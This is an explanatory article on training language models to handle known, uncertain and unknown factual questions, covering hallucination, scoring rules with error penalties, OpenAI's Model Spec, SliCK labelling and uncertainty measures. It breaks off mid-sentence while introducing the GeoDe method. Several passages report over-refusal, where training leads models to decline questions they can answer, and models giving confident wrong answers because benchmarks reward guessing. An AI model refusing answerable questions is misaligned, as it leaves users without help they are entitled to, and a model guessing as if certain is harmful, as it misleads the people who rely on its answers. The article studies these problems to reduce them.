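# Training language models to answer known, uncertain and unknown questions differently

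## Known, uncertain and unknown questions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people use them to look up facts. A model can give right and wrong answers in the same confident tone, and researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination. One remedy is to train the model to answer directly when it has the answer, answer more carefully when the answer is uncertain, and reply that it has no answer when it lacks one.

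Take one imaginary chatbot that cannot search the web, and ask it each of these three questions many times over.

| Question | What the chatbot answers | Class | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical symbol for gold? | "Au" every time | Known | "Au." |
| Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester? | "Oasis" six times in ten, other Manchester bands the rest of the time | Uncertain | "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not sure", or a few facts about the club with no band named |
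| What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | A different date nearly every time | Unknown | "I don't know." |

A known question is one that the model answers correctly and consistently from what it learned in training. An uncertain question is one that it answers correctly only some of the time, or one where it has learned related facts but cannot reliably give the answer. An unknown question is one whose answer the model does not have, though someone else may. For example, Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, certainly knows the date. The labels depend on both the question and the model. A larger model might name Oasis every time, which would make the Boardwalk question a known one for that model. A model's knowledge boundary is the line between what it can and cannot answer reliably. Researchers estimate it by sampling the model's answers or reading its internal activity.

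"I think it was Oasis" is a hedged answer, a direct answer marked as uncertain. The table's alternative is a related-knowledge reply, in which the model admits that it does not know the answer for sure and gives relevant facts it is confident of, without guessing. "I don't know" is an abstention. Most published research trains models only to choose between answering and abstaining, so there is much less evidence on uncertain questions than on known or unknown ones.

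### How a model stores facts, and why it answers without them

A model learns its facts in pretraining, the long first stage of training, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers that govern its calculations. Whatever the model retains about gold or Oasis is stored in these parameters, and it has no separate copy of the text to consult.

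*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research on how models recall facts. Given a question about a person, the model first combines the pieces of the name into one internal representation. Later layers then act like a lookup table, adding stored information about that name, and a final step selects the detail needed for the answer, such as the birthdate.

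They watched this mechanism form in small models trained on invented biographies. The models first learned which birthdates, universities and employers occur in general, without linking them to individuals. Their performance then plateaued for a while before they began to attach the right details to the right people. As soon as they did, they also began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in training. This explains much of why models give fluent wrong answers. A model learns what birthdates look like before it learns any particular person's, so it produces a date whether or not it has stored one for the person in question. The models were tiny by current standards, but earlier work had found that small models trained on such biographies store facts much as large ones do.

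It is harder to locate where a model stores a fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each matter for one person or thing. Suppressing one of these neurons erased recall of its subject and left others intact, though the effect varied across model families. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that a model can reach the same fact by several routes through its layers. The two results are compatible, since one neuron may give the model access to a subject, whose details it then retrieves by many routes, but neither gives researchers a way to look up what a model knows.

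A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it, which is one likely source of uncertain questions. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), the source of the Boardwalk question, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. The questions varied in wording and direction (who first played at the Boardwalk, and where Oasis first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet leading models of that generation failed to recall 25–33% when they had to answer without reasoning first. When allowed to reason, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

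A fact fails this test for "known" if the model does poorly on just one of the four phrasings, so many of the failures are probably questions that the model gets right some of the time. Developers are also especially likely to include Wikipedia in training data, so we can infer little from the 95–98% figure about the birthdays of private people.

Models have some internal signal of whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found patterns of activity in Google's small Gemma 2 models that appear almost exclusively for names the model can recall facts about, and other patterns that appear for names it cannot. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern in the smallest chat model, it declined nearly every question about unfamiliar names, and it could also be made to decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the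 "known" pattern made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The results do not cover partly known names, because the researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the rest.

An internal signal of uncertainty does not by itself lead a model to express uncertainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested GPT-2 and several Japanese models, none of them trained as chatbots, on familiar and unfamiliar questions. The models' word predictions were less certain on unfamiliar material, but they used phrases such as "not sure" no more often. The models were small and old and the question sets were short, but the result fits Ferrando and colleagues' observation that the internal patterns already exist after pretraining and that chat training puts them to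 use. Anthropic found that its chatbot Claude, which has had such training, declines to answer by default.

### Why guessing pays

Chatbots with this further training still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three dates, all wrong.

Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Some facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern that would let a model work them out. For such facts they prove a lower limit on the errors of a base model, meaning a model fresh from pretraining:

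error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text − small corrections

The facts that appear only once in the training text can be used to estimate how much is missing from it. If a fifth of birthday facts appear once, the base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. One correction to this limit is the model's miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities it assigns and the frequencies in the text. Ordinary pretraining keeps that gap small. A model that always replied "I don't know" would escape the limit because it would be badly calibrated, so later training could in principle remove the errors.

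That later stage, post-training, uses a few methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, developers supply pairs of replies with one marked as better, and the model learns to favour replies like the better ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely.

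Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random guess at Kalai's birthday, with one chance in 365 of being right, has a higher average score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests of models) they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

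Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the test's instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The chatbot has a 60% chance of being right about the Boardwalk. With a threshold of 0.5 an error costs one point, and answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 0.9 an error costs nine points, and answering loses three. Whether to answer an uncertain question thus depends on how much a mistake costs, while the gold question and the birthday question come out the same way under either rule.

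OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, gives figures from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On this test, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. The comparison shows how an accuracy score hides errors, but it cannot show that exam-style marking caused them, because the two models differ in much besides their readiness to abstain. OpenAI acknowledges that tests do not directly cause hallucinations, but argues that they contribute through the incentives they give developers.

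Preference training may be a more direct cause. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who compare replies often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the model learns this preference. Kalai and colleagues also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" leave out much of what a model can do, such as hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask the user a question. Their analysis does not cover how to choose among these.

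### Unknown, unanswerable and unsafe questions

Some people know Kalai's birthday even though the chatbot lacks it, but nobody knows the answer to "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" Such a question is unanswerable, as are questions that rest on a false premise or omit information needed to answer them. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between knowledge that one model's parameters lack and knowledge that no human has. It also identifies knowledge that a model can produce under some wordings of a question but not others, which accounts for much of what makes a question uncertain.

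Researchers can compile a list of unanswerable questions once and use it with every model, at least until events or science supply an answer. They have to find unknown questions again for each model and each new version. The two kinds of question also need different replies. Answering "I don't know" to a question about the stock market in ten years suggests that somebody else might know, so a better reply explains why nobody can.

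Refusing on safety grounds is different from declining for lack of knowledge, since a chatbot that declines to explain how to make a poison may well have the information. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention, distinguish declining because of the question, the model's lack of knowledge, and human values, and they call all three "abstention". Here the term means only declining for lack of knowledge, which Ferrando and colleagues call "knowledge refusal". Safety refusals can be worded in much the same way, so a simple count of refusals may mix the two.

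### From recognising unanswerable questions to saying more than "I don't know"

Early tests of whether models recognise the limits of knowledge relied on unanswerable questions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, published SelfAware, a set of 1,032 questions that three annotators independently judged unanswerable and 2,337 similar answerable ones. The unanswerable questions include open scientific disputes, matters of taste and sums with too many variables. The researchers counted a reply as uncertain if part of it resembled a stock expression of doubt. GPT-4 had the highest F1 score of the 20 models given instructions but no worked examples, at 75.47%. F1 falls both when a model misses unanswerable questions and when it expresses doubt about answerable ones. Two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. Both figures come from samples of only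 100 questions.

SelfAware's scoring is a more serious weakness for the present subject than its sample sizes. It treated every answerable question as one that models knew, because Wikipedia contains the answers, yet GPT-4 got only 42.64% of them right. A model that said "I don't know" to an answerable question whose answer it didn't know would have lost marks. The test can show whether a model recognises questions that nobody can answer, but it provides very little evidence of whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

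Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge of Knowledge*, trained models as well as testing them. Their data set, Known-Unknown Questions, matched 3,437 unanswerable ("unknown") questions with 3,447 answerable ones. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 models to answer the answerable questions and explain why the others have no answer. The F1 score of the 13-billion-parameter chat model rose from 0.545 to 0.788, a little above GPT-4's 0.762. The 7-billion-parameter chat model's score did not change, and accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly across the fine-tuned models.

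Other researchers targeted gaps in each model's own knowledge. According to Wen and colleagues, Yang and colleagues in 2023 replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and fine-tuned the model on the revised answers, and a method called R-Tuning likewise trained models on examples of refusal. Both improved abstention, but later studies found that such training can also make a model decline questions it could have answered, which is called over-refusal.

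Even when "I don't know" is the right reply, it doesn't help the person asking. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) proposed that models explain why they can't answer, and its human judges graded replies for helpfulness and comprehensibility as well as honesty. The paper again dealt with unanswerable questions, where there is a reason to explain. A chatbot that doesn't know Kalai's birthday has no reason to give except a gap in what it learned. To offer more than that admission, it has to add related facts it does know, such as Kalai's field and employer.

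## Deciding what the model should do with each kind of question

Before training a model, developers have to choose its response policy, which is the rule for what kind of reply each class of question should get. The questions about gold's symbol and Kalai's birthday are easy cases. The Boardwalk question has several defensible replies, and the choice among them depends on how useful a right answer would be, how much harm a wrong one would do, and what else the model could offer.

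### OpenAI's ranking of replies

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 27 October 2025 ranks five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). A model with no leading guess should reply "I don't know" or something similar, and one whose leading guess may well be wrong should use a phrase such as "I think". The model should mention its doubt whenever that would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when it is less certain or when an error could do more harm.

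The ranking doesn't include partial help, such as a related-knowledge reply, but several of the Spec's examples do. In one, the user asks for the MD5 hash of the word "gremlin", a 32-character string that a short program can compute but the model has not memorised. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits uncertainty and recommends a tool. In another, the user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI approves of asking for the name of the medicine, and it marks both a guess of ibuprofen and "I can't answer that" as violations. A third example is a hard competition maths problem. OpenAI finds only "minor issues" in an apology after two failed attempts and in a flawed solution that points out its own doubtful assumption, but it marks "This question is too hard for me" as a violation.

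OpenAI evidently wanted the model to do more than refuse when it had something useful to add. OpenAI didn't specify whether partial help is better than a correct but hedged answer, or how sure the model has to be of the help it gives.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when the company reorganised the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the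 old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But the ranking comes from a superseded version, so it is evidence only of what OpenAI wanted in October 2025.

The model also can't choose a reply from a ranking of outcomes alone, because it doesn't know in advance which outcome a reply will produce. "I think it was Oasis" will turn out to be either the second-best outcome or the fourth, while "I don't know" is always the third. Which reply is better depends on the chance that the answer is right and on how far apart the outcomes are in value, so the policy needs numbers for both.

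### The rule for two actions

Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule for tests starts from a confidence threshold and derives the penalty for errors. A developer choosing a policy can work in the other direction, from the penalty to the threshold. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, the values that Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use as a reward in training. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

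*p* − λ(1 − *p*).

This beats the zero for abstaining when *p*(1 + λ) > λ, or

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

The penalty λ should reflect how much harm an error does and how hard it is to catch. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that checking an answer can take milliseconds for trivia and hours for a formal proof. They suggest λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which put the threshold at 0.5 and about 0.99. At λ = 0 the threshold is zero and the model should always guess, as it should on most benchmarks. A general chatbot has no single correct λ, because the right reply depends on who is asking and why, as well as on what the model knows. A quiz player and a nurse, for example, may ask it the same question about a drug.

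Developers cannot rely on a model to apply a penalty for wrong answers just because the prompt states it. Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 leading models on school maths, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer (1, 5, 25 or 100 points), allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and neither rate changed much as the penalty rose. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points, while abstaining on everything would score zero. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which newer models have since overtaken, so the exact rates may be out of date. OpenAI has also built tests to measure how well its models follow the Spec, which Guo and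 Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*.

### Adding related knowledge as a third action

With λ = 3, the two-action rule has a threshold of 0.75. The chatbot has only a 60% chance of being right about the Boardwalk, so that question gets the same "I don't know" as Kalai's birthday, even though the chatbot has a good deal of information about the Boardwalk and almost none relevant to the birthday. A policy for three classes needs a third action, which is easy to add to the rule. The following illustration uses invented values.

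Let *q* be the probability that the related facts in a reply are true, *v* what they are worth to the user if true, and μ what they cost if false. The reply is then worth, on average,

*w* = *qv* − (1 − *q*)μ.

If *w* is positive, the model has something better than zero to fall back on, and a direct answer has to beat *w* instead of zero. It does so when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) > *w*, which rearranges to

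*p* > (λ + *w*)/(1 + λ).

Below that threshold, the model should offer the related facts. If *w* is negative, offering them is worse than abstaining, so the two-action rule applies again.

In this example, λ is still 3, true related facts earn a fifth as much as a right answer (*v* = 0.2), and false ones lose 1 point (μ = 1). If the facts are 95% likely to be true, *w* = 0.19 − 0.05 = 0.14, and the threshold for answering rises from 0.75 to 3.14/4 = 0.785. If they are only 80% likely to be true, *w* = 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, so a plain refusal is better.

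The break-even point is *q* = μ/(*v* + μ), about 0.83 with these values. The model therefore needs more confidence in the related facts than in a direct answer, where the threshold was 0.75. The reward for true facts is a fifth of the reward for a right answer, while the penalty for false ones is a third of the penalty for a wrong answer, so the model can gain less for each point it risks.

Longer replies are also riskier. Suppose each fact is 95% likely to be true, independently of the others, and a single false fact incurs the full penalty. If extra facts add nothing to *v*, a reply with three facts is worth 0.03 and a reply with four is worth −0.02. The result is better if each extra fact is useful in its own right, but adding facts the user has no use for can only lower a reply's worth.

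A small *v* also keeps the third action from displacing direct answers. Since *w* can't exceed *v*, the threshold in this example can't exceed 3.2/4 = 0.8. If *v* were 0.8 and the facts were certain, the threshold would be 0.95, and the model would do best to sidestep questions that it gets right nine times in ten. This would be over-refusal, even though the replies would be informative. Developers who ask people or other models to grade replies could cause it by accident if the graders are too generous to informative replies that don't answer the question.

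Once *p* is below the threshold, the choice between offering related knowledge and plainly refusing depends only on *q*, *v* and μ. The chatbot may know that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club and something about the bands that played there, so *q* is high. It has no reliable facts about Wilson Brown, the basketball player who does not exist, so both *p* and *q* are close to zero. Uncertain and unknown questions thus differ in *q* as well as *p*. A developer who sorts questions only by how often the model answers correctly will not know which of them suit a related-knowledge reply.

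A high *q* is not enough either. When someone asks for Kalai's birthday, a chatbot may be 95% sure of Kalai's field and employer, but those facts are of very little use to someone who wants the date. If *v* is 0.02, then *w* is −0.03, so "I don't know" is the better reply. The same facts might be much more useful to someone trying to identify the right Kalai.

### Other replies to an uncertain question

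Offering related knowledge is one of several options between answering directly and refusing. The table shows the same kind of calculation for the Boardwalk question, again with λ = 3 and invented values. The last row assumes the chatbot can search the web.

| Reply | Assumption | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| "Oasis." | Right 60% of the time | 0.60 − 1.20 = −0.60 |
| "Could you tell me more about the band?" | The user has nothing to add, and the extra turn costs 0.1 | −0.10 |
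| "I don't know." | None | 0 |
| "I think it was Oasis, but I'm not sure." | Worth 0.7 if right, costs 1 if wrong | 0.42 − 0.40 = 0.02 |
| "A Manchester band." | Certainly true, but worth only 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Facts about the club, with no band named | *q* = 0.95, *v* = 0.2, μ = 1 | 0.14 |
| A web search, then an answer | Right 95% of the time, and the search costs 0.2 | 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.60 |

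Different assumptions would change the order, and each action has conditions under which it wins.

**A hedged answer** is suitable when the model has one leading guess and the user will treat it as a guess. With the table's values, it scores higher than offering related knowledge once *p* is above 0.67, and a direct answer scores higher once *p* is above 0.87. At 60%, the Boardwalk question falls just below the range for hedging. Hedging helps only if it reduces the penalty for an error by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right answer. Here it reduces the penalty by two-thirds and the value by 30%. If users ignore "I think" and act on the answer, a wrong hedged answer loses the full 3 points, and the model would always do at least as well by either answering directly or abstaining.

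OpenAI's examples treat unnecessary hedging as a fault. The MD5 hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, and if the model gives it correctly but adds "If I remember correctly", OpenAI marks the answer as having minor issues. When a user asks why one company wants to buy another, a reply that only stresses how hard the question is to answer is a violation. The approved reply gives the reported and possible reasons and notes that neither company has confirmed them.

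**A less specific answer** gives up precision to gain reliability. OpenAI says that a model asked how many species of megafauna (large animals) died out in the last ice age should reply "over 100" or "100-150", not 127. This works when the model's wrong guesses are close to the truth. Suppose a model gives the right year for a battle 40% of the time and the right decade 95% of the time, and the decade is worth half as much as the year. Naming the year then scores −1.4 points on average, and naming the decade scores 0.325, well above the 0.14 for related knowledge. Naming the decade also answers the question, which related knowledge does not. A less specific answer fails on Kalai's birthday, because the model's guesses are scattered across the calendar and no range narrow enough to be useful is likely to contain the true date.

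**A clarifying question** helps when the user has the missing information. *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a legal chatbot, "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" The chatbot finds the correct law, under which employees qualify after two years, and replies yes, but the user has worked there for only fourteen months. Baidya's rule is to answer when nothing is missing, ask when the user could supply what is missing, and abstain when no reply from the user would help.

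Baidya tested whether a model could learn this rule, using questions from four existing data sets. His starting systems retrieve passages from a document collection and have a language model answer from them. The most elaborate system he built without further training had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the three actions) of 35.3%. One system with better retrieval hallucinated on 51.7% of questions, compared with 42.7% for the basic system, apparently because more plausible passages made it more likely to answer. Baidya then fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 9,000 examples to choose among the three actions. Macro F1 rose to 55.6%, the hallucination rate fell to 33.8%, and the model abstained on 58.1% of the questions that called for it, up from 13.3%.

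These results show that a model can learn three actions at once, though not yet reliably. They are weaker evidence about uncertain questions in the sense used here, because the information is missing from the user's question or the documents, not from the model's memory. More detail from the user would not help the chatbot recall who played at the Boardwalk.

Clarifying questions also take up the user's time. OpenAI advises weighing that against the consequences of a wrong assumption. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants" and nothing indicates which of several teams they mean, the model should ask.

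**Finding the source of the uncertainty** may have to come before any of these. *Do not Abstain!* (2025) introduced ConfuseBench, a test in which a model may be unsure because it lacks a document, because the query is ambiguous or because the problem is beyond its ability. A search can supply a document and a clarifying question can resolve an ambiguity, but neither makes the model more capable. The models tested often failed to identify the cause. They tended to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous query and overlook their own limitations, and weaker models did so more. A model trained to ask whenever it is unsure could easily make the same mistake and ask users questions whose answers would not help it.

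**A search or other tool call** raises the probability of being right before the model commits itself. If the tool raises that probability to *r* and costs *c* in time and money, calling it and then answering is worth

*r* − λ(1 − *r*) − *c*.

The same calculation applies to a clarifying question, with the user as the source of the missing information. With the table's values, a search is worth 0.6, and a direct answer from memory beats it only when *p* is above 0.9. When *p* is between 0.75 and 0.9, the model should answer from memory if it has no tools but search if it has them. Uncertain questions with a lower *p* benefit even more from a search, and so do unknown questions if someone has published the answer. A private person's birthday may not be online, in which case *r* stays low and the model has used a search and still has to abstain.

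OpenAI's Spec also recommends using reasoning and tools to become more confident where appropriate. In its example about the population of Paraguay, the model searches the web instead of relying on a census figure that is probably out of date. Reasoning before answering uses fewer resources than a search. Calderon and colleagues found that it often recovers facts that a model has stored but cannot recall directly, so it is especially promising for uncertain questions. A related-knowledge reply therefore makes most sense when the model has no tools, or has already searched and reasoned without success.

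### The case for a plain refusal

Baidya describes abstention as a safe floor, which avoids harm but gives the user no useful information. It is still the best reply when every alternative has a negative expected score, which is more likely when the stakes are high. If a reply loses 10 points for false related facts about a medicine and still gains 0.2 for true ones, the model should include such facts only when it is more than 98% sure of them. A developer who raises λ for medical questions should usually raise μ as well.

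A plain refusal is also easier to grade than a reply that offers related knowledge. A short program can recognise "I don't know", but somebody has to check every claim in a related-knowledge reply. If nobody does, training may reward claims that only sound right, making these replies a new source of hallucinations.

Other software can also act on a clear refusal. Mohamadi and colleagues ordered a series of models from most to least cautious and passed each question to the next model whenever one abstained. On logic puzzles, the series answered 88.1% correctly and averaged 2.2 attempts per puzzle. Asking the same model again whenever it abstained raised one model's accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. A related-knowledge reply could trigger the same hand-over if it contained an equally clear marker, but without one, the software might mistake a few paragraphs about Manchester clubs for an answer.

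## Sorting questions by what the model knows

Every rule for choosing a reply starts from *p*, the model's chance of answering a question correctly. Nobody can read *p* off a model's parameters, so developers usually estimate it by asking the same question many times:

1. Collect questions with reference answers, on the kinds of subject the chatbot will face.
2. Ask the model each question several times with varied prompts. Set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, above zero, so that a shaky answer has a chance to change.
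3. Grade each answer against the reference answer.
4. Work out the share of answers that are right.
5. Set two cut-offs. Questions at or above the upper one are known, questions below the lower one are unknown, and the rest are uncertain.

Answers are hard to grade accurately. In a pilot for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) asked in English about 200 facts on Arab culture and found only 6 known. The count rose to 30 once they accepted alternative names and spellings. Their final grader still had an estimated error rate of 4.6–13.4%, depending on the model, and mostly erred by rejecting answers that a second model judged correct. Such errors mislabel known questions as unknown, and training on those labels would teach a model to refuse questions it can answer.

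The procedure also measures only *p*, so it cannot identify the questions that suit a related-knowledge reply. To find those, a developer would have to run the same steps on the surrounding facts, for example by asking what the Boardwalk was and which city it was in.

### The four levels of SliCK

The best-known version of this procedure is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman, Yona and colleagues introduced in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They put ten different sets of worked examples in front of each question. For each set, they took one answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, and 16 at a higher temperature, for a total of 170 answers per question. Their "Unknown" label became less accurate when they used fewer than ten sets.

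| SliCK level | Ten answers at temperature zero | 160 answers at a higher temperature | Nearest of the three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Not considered | Known |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Not considered | Uncertain |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | Uncertain, or unknown if right answers are very rare |
| Unknown | None right | None right | Unknown |

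The last column is an inference, since Gekhman and colleagues built SliCK to study how models learn new facts, not to choose replies. WeaklyKnown is the category least suited to choosing replies. Suppose the chatbot's guesses at Kalai's birthday were spread evenly over the year. It would have about a 36% chance of guessing the right date at least once in 160 tries. If it did, SliCK would classify the question as WeaklyKnown, although "I don't know" would still be the right reply. Setting the cut-off for unknown questions above zero avoids this. Aijaz and colleagues take eight answers and call a question unknown if fewer than a quarter are right, and known if at least three-quarters are.

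Researchers often discard the middle levels. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions to separate learning new facts from forgetting old ones. That made sense for their experiment, but a developer training a model to give three kinds of reply needs the questions they removed.

### How far ten samples can be trusted

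Few developers will want to pay for 170 answers per question. Suppose instead that they take ten and label a question known if at least eight are right. A question that the model gets right 70% of the time should count as uncertain under this rule. If the samples are independent, its chance of getting eight or more right is

45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3² + 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.233 + 0.121 + 0.028 ≈ 0.38.

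So the developer would label it "known" in about 38% of draws. More samples help, but slowly. The table gives the chance of a "known" label when the cut-off stays at 80%.

| Model's true success rate | 10 samples | 20 samples | 40 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% | 11% | 2% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

A stricter cut-off takes less compute than more samples, but it also excludes many questions the model usually gets right. If the developer requires ten right answers out of ten, the 70% question passes only 3% of the time, but a question with a 90% success rate passes only 35% of the time. Most questions like the second would then land in the middle band, where the model would learn to hedge on answers it nearly always gets right.

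The middle band also has to be wide compared with the sampling noise. With ten samples, the standard error of a 70% success rate is about 14 percentage points, so questions would land in a band only 20 points wide largely by chance. One compromise is to leave gaps between the classes by counting questions with nine or ten right answers as known, those with three to six as uncertain and those with none as unknown, and dropping the rest. A question with a 70% success rate is then dropped half the time and labeled "known" 15% of the time.

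When Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new answers to each of 5,004 questions, 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known labels stayed the same, but only 59.6% of the uncertain labels did. The uncertain class, which three-way training adds, therefore has the least reliable labels.

They also cut the cost of labelling by a factor of two to three for the most expensive models by sampling in two stages. A single wrong answer identified an unknown question with 91–97% precision, so only the remaining questions needed four or more samples. But this shortcut worked so well because uncertain questions were rare in their collection. A question that the model gets right 40% of the time has a 60% chance of a wrong first answer, which would get it labelled unknown without further sampling. The shortcut is therefore risky for developers who want many uncertain questions.

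### Signals that need no reference answers

Sampling can also work without an answer key. If the model gives the same answer nine times in ten, it probably has something stored, and if it gives ten different answers, it probably doesn't. To compare answers properly, a developer has to group those that mean the same thing, such as "Oasis" and "the band Oasis". Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, measures how scattered the groups are:

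*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers of "Au" give an entropy of 0. Six answers of "Oasis" and four different other bands give 1.77 bits. Ten different birthdays give 3.32 bits, the most that ten answers can. Two cut-offs on this scale would again produce three classes, though what they measure is consistency, which is not the same as being right.

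Another measure, which takes less compute, is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to words as it writes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, compared it with seven other measures of confidence on three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. Entropy had the best balanced score, which is the average of the scores on the two kinds of question, on all three sets. On Known-Unknown Questions it scored 78.2% on the unanswerable questions and 61.4% on the answerable ones, for a balanced score of 69.8%, compared with 61.5% for the next best measure. As with SelfAware, these results are only indirect evidence about gaps in one model's own knowledge. Wang and Lu also used changes in entropy to steer a program that writes new questions near the boundary of what a model knows, which might be a way to collect uncertain questions.

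All these methods need the model to write at least one answer, whereas query-level uncertainty is estimated before it writes anything. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) prompted models to say "Yes" or "No" to whether they could answer a question accurately. Before the model generated a reply, they calculated the probability of "Yes" at many points inside it and took a weighted average, with most weight on the last layer and the last word. They evaluated this average by AUROC, the chance that it is higher for a question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the AUROC was between 0.647 and 0.719 for three models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters.

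Those scores are too low for the method to label training data on its own, but it is fast. On school maths problems it took 0.3 seconds per question and scored 0.668, while semantic entropy took about 152 seconds and scored 0.600. The best method that needed an answer took 25 seconds and scored 0.685.

Asking a model whether it knows an answer is not a very reliable way to sort questions. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models TriviaQA questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. GPT 5.2 correctly answered 54% of the questions it had said it didn't know, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 82%. Using those replies as labels would train the models to refuse many questions they can answer. The check is easy to repeat on newer models.

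Another way to sort questions is with an activation probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether it will get a question right. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents the text so far at one layer of the model. Training a probe requires graded answers, but the trained probe can sort new questions without them. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on three models and reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.95 in separating known questions from those the model never answered correctly in eight attempts. They did not test uncertain questions, so their result does not show that a probe can identify them.

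### Removing the borderline questions

Borderline questions cause trouble even when there are only two classes. Many training methods ask each question once, keep the answer if it was right, and replace it with "I don't know" if it was wrong. If the model gets a question right half the time, its label is random, and two very similar questions can end up with opposite labels. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) identifies lucky guesses and formatting failures as further sources of bad labels. A model trained on such data gets contradictory examples of where its knowledge ends, and may refuse too much or keep hallucinating.

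Their method, GeoDe, uses a probe to decide which questions to leave out. It works in three stages:

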